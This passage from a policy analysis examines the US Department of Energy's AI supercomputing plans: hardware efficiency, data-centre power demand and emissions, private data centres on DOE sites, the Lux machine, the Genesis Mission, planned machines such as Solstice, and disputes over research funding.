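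Algorithms have produced the largest single improvement. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's, and it matched or beat the Llama model on most standard tests. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 2 gigawatt-hours at the chips' rated power, which is less than the Llama run would need on hardware that met Stevens's target. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and better training data may explain some of the gain, but the model appeared only five months after Meta's, and hardware takes far longer to improve by that much.

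### DOE's efficiency research

In 2022, before FASST, DOE started Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), a voluntary effort in which companies, universities and laboratories pledged to work towards doubling the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years. Ten doublings over 20 years would raise efficiency about 1,000-fold. Nvidia's chips have kept up with that pace since 2022 if each generation is measured at the lowest precision it uses for training. At BF16, their efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.2 in four years, while the plan called for a factor of four. Precision can't be lowered much further, so future doublings would have to come from new materials, devices and ways of joining memory to processors.

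The department also funded research of this kind. In September 2024 it awarded $68 million to 11 AI projects, whose topics included energy-efficient algorithms and hardware. That December it announced $179 million for three microelectronics research centres lasting up to four years. Both sums are small compared with the $1 billion a year that planners had tentatively planned for FASST's computing. EES2's position weakened in late 2025, when DOE merged the energy-efficiency office that ran it into a new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. It is unclear how much of the programme continues.

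### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. The three exascale machines would use about 0.8 terawatt-hours a year at full load, less than half a percent of the 2023 data centre total, so their efficiency has almost no effect on national demand.

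Total energy use equals the amount of computing divided by its efficiency. If efficiency doubles and people do three times as much computing, energy use rises by half. Greater efficiency also makes computing cheaper, which encourages people to do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it cancels the whole saving. According to Berkeley's figures, data-centre electricity use stayed near 60 terawatt-hours a year in the mid-2010s, even though computing grew quickly, because operators moved work into larger and more efficient facilities. It then roughly tripled as companies installed GPUs for AI.

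Efficiency at Oak Ridge improved about 125 times, but energy use still quadrupled because computing grew 500-fold. Stevens's plan depended on more efficient hardware and would probably also have increased electricity use. Training ten models a year at 10^26 operations each would take about 69 gigawatt-hours on hardware that met his target, more than a single Llama run takes on Frontier today.

Large commercial machines already need more power than the laboratories can supply. Solstice, a machine that DOE and Nvidia announced for Argonne in 2025, is planned to have 100,000 GPUs. At the rack power given above, that many B200s would draw about 167 megawatts, or 200 megawatts with a PUE of 1.2, which is over twice the capacity of Livermore's upgraded building.

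### Private data centres on DOE land

DOE owns large sites left over from nuclear weapons work, many with strong grid connections and plenty of water. In April 2025 it identified 16 that could hold AI data centres, and in July it chose four to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). Developers would lease the land, pay for everything and bring new power generation. DOE later added Portsmouth, a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio that has become by far the largest project.

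| Site | Developer | Data centre | Planned generation | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy (SoftBank) | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts, 9.2 of it gas | Ground broken, March 2026 |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas | Partnership announced, July 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts, gas and later nuclear | Lease negotiations from July 2026 |
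| Idaho | Unclear | Not set | Preference for new technologies | Selections due December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | None | Not set | Not set | Proposals not accepted, August 2026 |

The Ohio site announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) would, at full load, use half as much electricity as all US data centres combined used in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) put the cost of the gas-fired generation at roughly $33 billion and reported that SoftBank planned to install it by the end of the decade. The Department of Energy held a groundbreaking ceremony on 20 March, the day of the announcement (Department of Energy, 2026).

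Paducah's developers expect to finish construction in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement. DOE expects the site to send surplus electricity to the grid. The margin looks small, since 2 gigawatts of gas would serve a 1.8-gigawatt campus and gas plants need regular maintenance. NextEra also plans up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, which can cover short gaps but do not generate electricity. At Savannah River, the NNSA (2026) stressed that choosing Amentum for negotiations was not a final lease award.

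DOE had about 44,000 acres available at its Idaho site and planned to favour advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants and underground cold storage there, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. Part of the land has already been studied for a small nuclear power plant that the company NuScale cancelled in 2023, RadWaste & Materials Monitor reported.

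Oak Ridge had the closest link to laboratory computing. In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, DOE officials described a lease there as a chance to "anchor" a partnership with the national laboratories. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE then turned to Ohio and Kentucky. Neither the Paducah nor the Savannah River announcement reserves any computing for the laboratories. These projects ease the industry's shortage of power, but the laboratories would still have to negotiate for a share of the machines.

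### Whether location matters more than efficiency

Lockwood skipped RFI question 2(c), on support for energy-efficient hardware, and discussed energy under question 3(b), on efficient models. He objected to the premise, arguing that carbon emissions drive climate change and depend on where a machine gets its electricity as well as how much it uses. By his rough estimate from 2022 data, a 20-megawatt supercomputer in California has the same carbon footprint as one of 16 megawatts in Illinois, 13 in Tennessee or 9 in New Mexico.

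His ratios can be applied to the three exascale machines.

| Machine | Actual power (megawatts) | Californian power with the same emissions | The same, per FP64 exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (California) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 16 |
| Frontier (Tennessee) | 24.6 | 37.9 | 28 |
| Aurora (Illinois) | 38.7 | 48.4 | 48 |

Frontier draws 17% less power than El Capitan but causes about 28% more emissions, so Lockwood is right that efficiency alone can mislead. Aurora emits almost three times as much as El Capitan for the same FP64 work, mostly because it is less efficient. Among these three sites, location changes emissions by a factor of about 1.5 at most. Meeting Stevens's target at BF16 would cut emissions by a factor of about 7 compared with El Capitan, if DOE did not use the gain to do more computing.

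Lockwood also complained that DOE keeps its supercomputers in places that get over half their energy from coal and gas. That was true of New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, but not of the states with exascale machines. Illinois gets about half its electricity from nuclear plants, and Tennessee gets more than half from nuclear and hydroelectric plants. State averages are an imperfect guide, because electricity crosses state lines and a large new machine may cause a gas plant to generate more even where the average supply is clean.

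His remedy was for DOE to work with AI companies, which had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 or 2040. The projects on DOE land have instead moved away from net zero. If Portsmouth's 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants ran all year, they would emit about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 100 times the emissions from powering all three exascale machines.

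## Industry partnerships and the machines announced since 2025

DOE has usually bought its largest supercomputers by paying companies to develop the parts and holding a tender years before delivery. In October 2025 it introduced a second method, in which a company pays part of the cost of a machine and gets part of the computing time. One machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, now runs under this arrangement. The largest, Solstice at Argonne, was still being planned in mid-2026.

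### From tenders to shared costs

DOE used the older method to acquire Frontier. In 2017 it gave AMD, Cray and four other companies $258 million to develop technology for exascale machines, and required them to pay at least 40% of the total cost. It opened the tender for Frontier in April 2018 and chose Cray and AMD a year later. The machine first appeared in the TOP500 in May 2022.

This method lets DOE influence the design, because vendors are still developing the chips when they bid. It also requires DOE to guess what researchers will need four or more years ahead, which is especially hard in AI because Nvidia and AMD now release new chips about once a year.

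Sharing costs with companies would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). However, DOE is still using a traditional tender to buy Discovery, a larger Oak Ridge machine announced the same day as Lux and due for delivery in 2028. It put the combined public and private investment in the two machines at more than $1 billion, but did not break the sum down by machine or investor.

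### The Genesis Mission

Four weeks later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. He put DOE in charge of building a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and scientific data, which largely overlaps with FASST's four pillars. In testimony that DOE published that December, Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the programme, said it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure research productivity or impact, so it will be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded.

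Trump gave DOE 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. The deadline was in August 2026, about three months before Lux opened, so any demonstration by then had to use older or rented machines.

Companies and universities take part through a consortium. A March 2026 presentation by the DOE Office of Science (2026) covered its launch. By July, the consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

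The first money came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, which included $150 million for scientific AI models at DOE. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE announced $320 million for AI projects in December, most of it for the national laboratories. Burt reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and DOE named the first 278 projects. By October there were 297 projects, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Partners had promised at least another $800 million, according to DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

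For comparison, the original FASST bill would have authorised $12 billion over five years. It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money, or how much will pay for computers.

### Lux

Lux has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in about 500 servers. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates it, lists its peak as 20 exaflops at FP8 and 40 at FP4. AMD rates the chip half as fast at BF16 as at FP8, so Lux's BF16 peak is about 10 exaflops. That is around two-thirds of Frontier's, with about a ninth as many GPUs. Lux is much further behind Frontier at FP64. It entered the TOP500 in November 2026 in 14th place with 220.79 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's score.

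DOE had promised Lux for early 2026. In a post from around July, AMD described it as still under construction and expected the first funded projects to start in October. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* on 20 November that it was live. Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, compared with four years from Frontier's tender to its first ranking. Co-investment explains only part of the difference. AMD was already selling the MI355X when DOE announced Lux, while Frontier needed chips that AMD had not finished designing. Frontier is also a far bigger machine.

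The partners split Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year equally. That total is about 80% of what 500 servers could provide running nonstop. Half goes to Genesis Mission projects. OLCF reserves the other half for paid use, which includes AMD's own development and testing. AMD can also bring in new customers and help them adapt their software to its chips. This is valuable to AMD because its main obstacle is that most AI software was written for Nvidia. DOE gets a modern AI machine sooner and for less public money, and keeps control of its operation and security. Neither side has announced the size of AMD's contribution, so outsiders cannot judge whether half the computing time is a fair return.

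The public half is small by the standards of frontier training. At BF16 and 35% utilisation, its 1.75 million node-hours provide about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training at FP8 could double that to nearly 10^26. Genesis researchers could train about one of the ten models that Stevens wanted DOE to produce each year if they used their whole yearly share on it.

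### Who gets time on the machines

Researchers normally get time on Frontier and Aurora through open competitions. The largest, INCITE, allocates up to 60% of the time. Scientists from any country can apply, and reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific merit and how well it would use the machine. Winners pay nothing if they publish their results. A second competition, ALCC, gives preference to projects that serve DOE's priorities. The laboratories distribute the remaining time themselves, often to newcomers who need to test their software.

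These competitions suit projects much smaller than a frontier training run. A typical INCITE award on Frontier is around a million node-hours. Repeating the Llama run there would take about 20 million node-hours, even at 35% utilisation, and would displace about 20 projects.

Buying time on Lux is simpler. A paying project can start in any month and keep its results private. However, OLCF requires customers to buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period, enough to run 400 servers for 18 days. Ten purchases of that size would use up the paid half of Lux for a year. This arrangement suits a company that wants a few large runs without a long cloud contract, but it does little for the small companies and new research teams that DOE asked about in RFI question 2(b).

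Lockwood answered that question mainly by discussing how DOE should choose projects. He wanted AI specialists from outside government research to help review proposals, because most of the country's AI expertise is in industry and these specialists would recognise ideas that had already failed there. He also wanted faster decisions, even if more of the chosen projects failed. Lux's monthly start dates offer that speed, but only to paying customers.

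### The machines still to come

Six more large machines are at various stages.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | GPUs | Promised date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 | Probably not open by late November 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia, first Blackwell, now Vera Rubin | None at announcement | Planning in July 2026 |
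| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not given | 2026 | Early-access system on DOE's March 2026 timeline |
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not given | 2027, then 2027–28 | First test hardware due in summer 2026 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not given | 2027, then 2027–28 | First test hardware due in summer 2026 |
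| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD MI430X, number not given | 2028 | In development |

Mission will do classified work for the NNSA, and Vision will do open research, including on foundation models. In 2025 Nvidia expected both to be operating in 2027. NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 but does not say which machine will come first.

Nvidia (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, but it missed that date. In July, ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a web page from Argonne's computing facility, still described the laboratory as working to develop and deploy it. Amir reported in November that Lux was the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, which implies that Equinox had not opened by then.

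Solstice is much less certain. Nvidia's announcement placed the machine at Argonne and mentioned industry investment, but DOE gave no delivery date. Lockwood wrote in an undated note that it was unclear who was paying or where the machine would stand. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies for advice on a national AI supercomputing centre with 100,000 GPUs. The laboratory wanted private investors to provide most of the money and had Nvidia as its anchor partner. The centre is almost certainly Solstice or its home, since the laboratory, supplier and number of GPUs all match. If so, DOE announced its largest AI machine at least nine months before settling how to finance it.

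### What 2,200 exaflops means

Nvidia advertised a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice but did not state the precision. That is 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* suggested that the figure referred to FP4 or FP8. Nvidia's chip ratings point to FP4 with sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when half of a model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. Developers rarely train large models this way. Without sparsity, each GPU reaches about 10 petaflops at FP4, 5 at FP8 and 2.5 at BF16. At those rates, the two machines as first announced would have had 550 exaflops at FP8, or 275 at BF16, which is an eighth of the advertised figure.

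Nvidia has since changed the design of Solstice. According to gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said that Solstice would use the newer Vera Rubin chips and reach 5,000 exaflops. He was speaking at a May 2026 event described in Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*. That speed is equivalent to 50 petaflops per GPU, Nvidia's rating for inference at FP4. Solstice's advertised speed thus rose 2.5-fold from the original 2,000 exaflops, while its BF16 peak rose only from about 250 to 400 exaflops.

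The next table gives peak speeds without sparsity for the three machines with known GPU counts.

| Machine | Running in December 2026? | FP8 exaflops | BF16 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Equinox | Probably not | 50 | 25 |
| Solstice, with Vera Rubin | No | 1,750 | 400 |

Stevens had wanted 20 AI exaflops in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Lux matches that number at FP8 but opened about seven weeks late, and at BF16 it provides only half. His figure for fiscal 2027 is 100 exaflops. Lux and Equinox together would reach 70 at FP8 and 35 at BF16, so DOE would need a substantial contribution from Doudna or an early part of Solstice to meet it. (The older exascale machines do not count towards it, because Stevens wanted separate ones for training.)

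His later targets depend almost entirely on Solstice. If DOE completed it by September 2030, the three machines would have about 1,820 exaflops at FP8, well above the 1,000 he wanted by then. At BF16 they would have 435, below even his fiscal 2029 figure of 500. Solstice could still finish a 10^26-FLOP training run in a little over eight days, using the whole machine at BF16 and 35% utilisation, so ten such runs would take about 12 weeks. DOE has not announced how it would divide the machine's time between its researchers and the investors.

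### Company models and cloud computing

The laboratories can also use models that companies have trained. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, an Nvidia-based supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, so staff can use the model with classified data without sending any to OpenAI, although they still depend on the company for new versions. In December 2025 DOE signed agreements on the Genesis Mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

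Argonne is adding smaller machines. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* lists Minerva and Tara, to run trained models (inference), and Janus, to train staff and students. Minerva and Tara fit Stevens's plan for separate inference servers.

Cloud companies provide some of the computing DOE needs while it waits for its own hardware. Under the Argonne partnership, Oracle was to give researchers immediate access to Nvidia GPUs in its cloud, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). ORNL says Lux also uses Oracle's cloud technology, so laboratory machines and cloud services are becoming harder to distinguish.

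Microsoft committed a smaller amount, $60 million, to the Genesis Mission in July 2026. Of this, $40 million is cloud and AI credit for researchers over three years, and the rest is engineering help. Burt calls the commitment "a mere drop in the bucket". At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, the credit would buy 10 million GPU-hours, a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It could support many small projects, but not a frontier training run.

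### Whether DOE can still influence hardware

Lockwood wrote in response to RFI question 2(a) that DOE no longer buys enough to sustain competition among hardware makers on its own. He noted that four customers had provided almost half of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, and that each had spent more than DOE's computing programmes could afford. A few large companies therefore decide what chip makers build, and he advised DOE to align its plans with the AI industry's as far as possible.

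DOE's recent choices mostly support him. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for five of the seven new machines and AMD for the other two. Intel, which made Aurora's GPUs, supplies none, and neither do the small chip companies in Argonne's testbed. Solstice's switch to Vera Rubin also suggests that DOE is following Nvidia's product schedule.

Traditional purchases give DOE more room to influence the hardware. AMD says that Discovery's MI430X will have full native FP64, which Nvidia has reduced in its recent AI chips. Los Alamos has worked with Nvidia for years on general-purpose processors with faster access to memory, and NNSA describes Mission and Vision as joint designs. These examples partly answer question 2(d), on hardware for science. DOE is hedging rather than following Lockwood's suggestion to rely on BF16. It takes standard AI chips for the shared machines and pays for more specialised ones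 at Oak Ridge.

### The dispute over research funds

Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the Genesis Mission's goals hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the programme should be part of a wider research portfolio and could not replace the work of other agencies. AI models for science need new experimental data, so cuts elsewhere could eventually reduce the data available to train them.

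Another complaint is that DOE is diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil has rejected reports that his office is doing this, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. But he told Congress in December 2025 that the programme would draw on existing DOE investments as well as new money. Congress gave the Office of Science about $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, only 2% more than the year before. With so small an increase, hundreds of new AI projects probably displace some other research, unless many are existing AI work under a new name.

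Gil's own solution, he told Axios, is for Congress to increase research funding and pass a bipartisan law that makes the Genesis Mission permanent. FASST's supporters also sought more funding and a permanent law in 2024, but they got neither.
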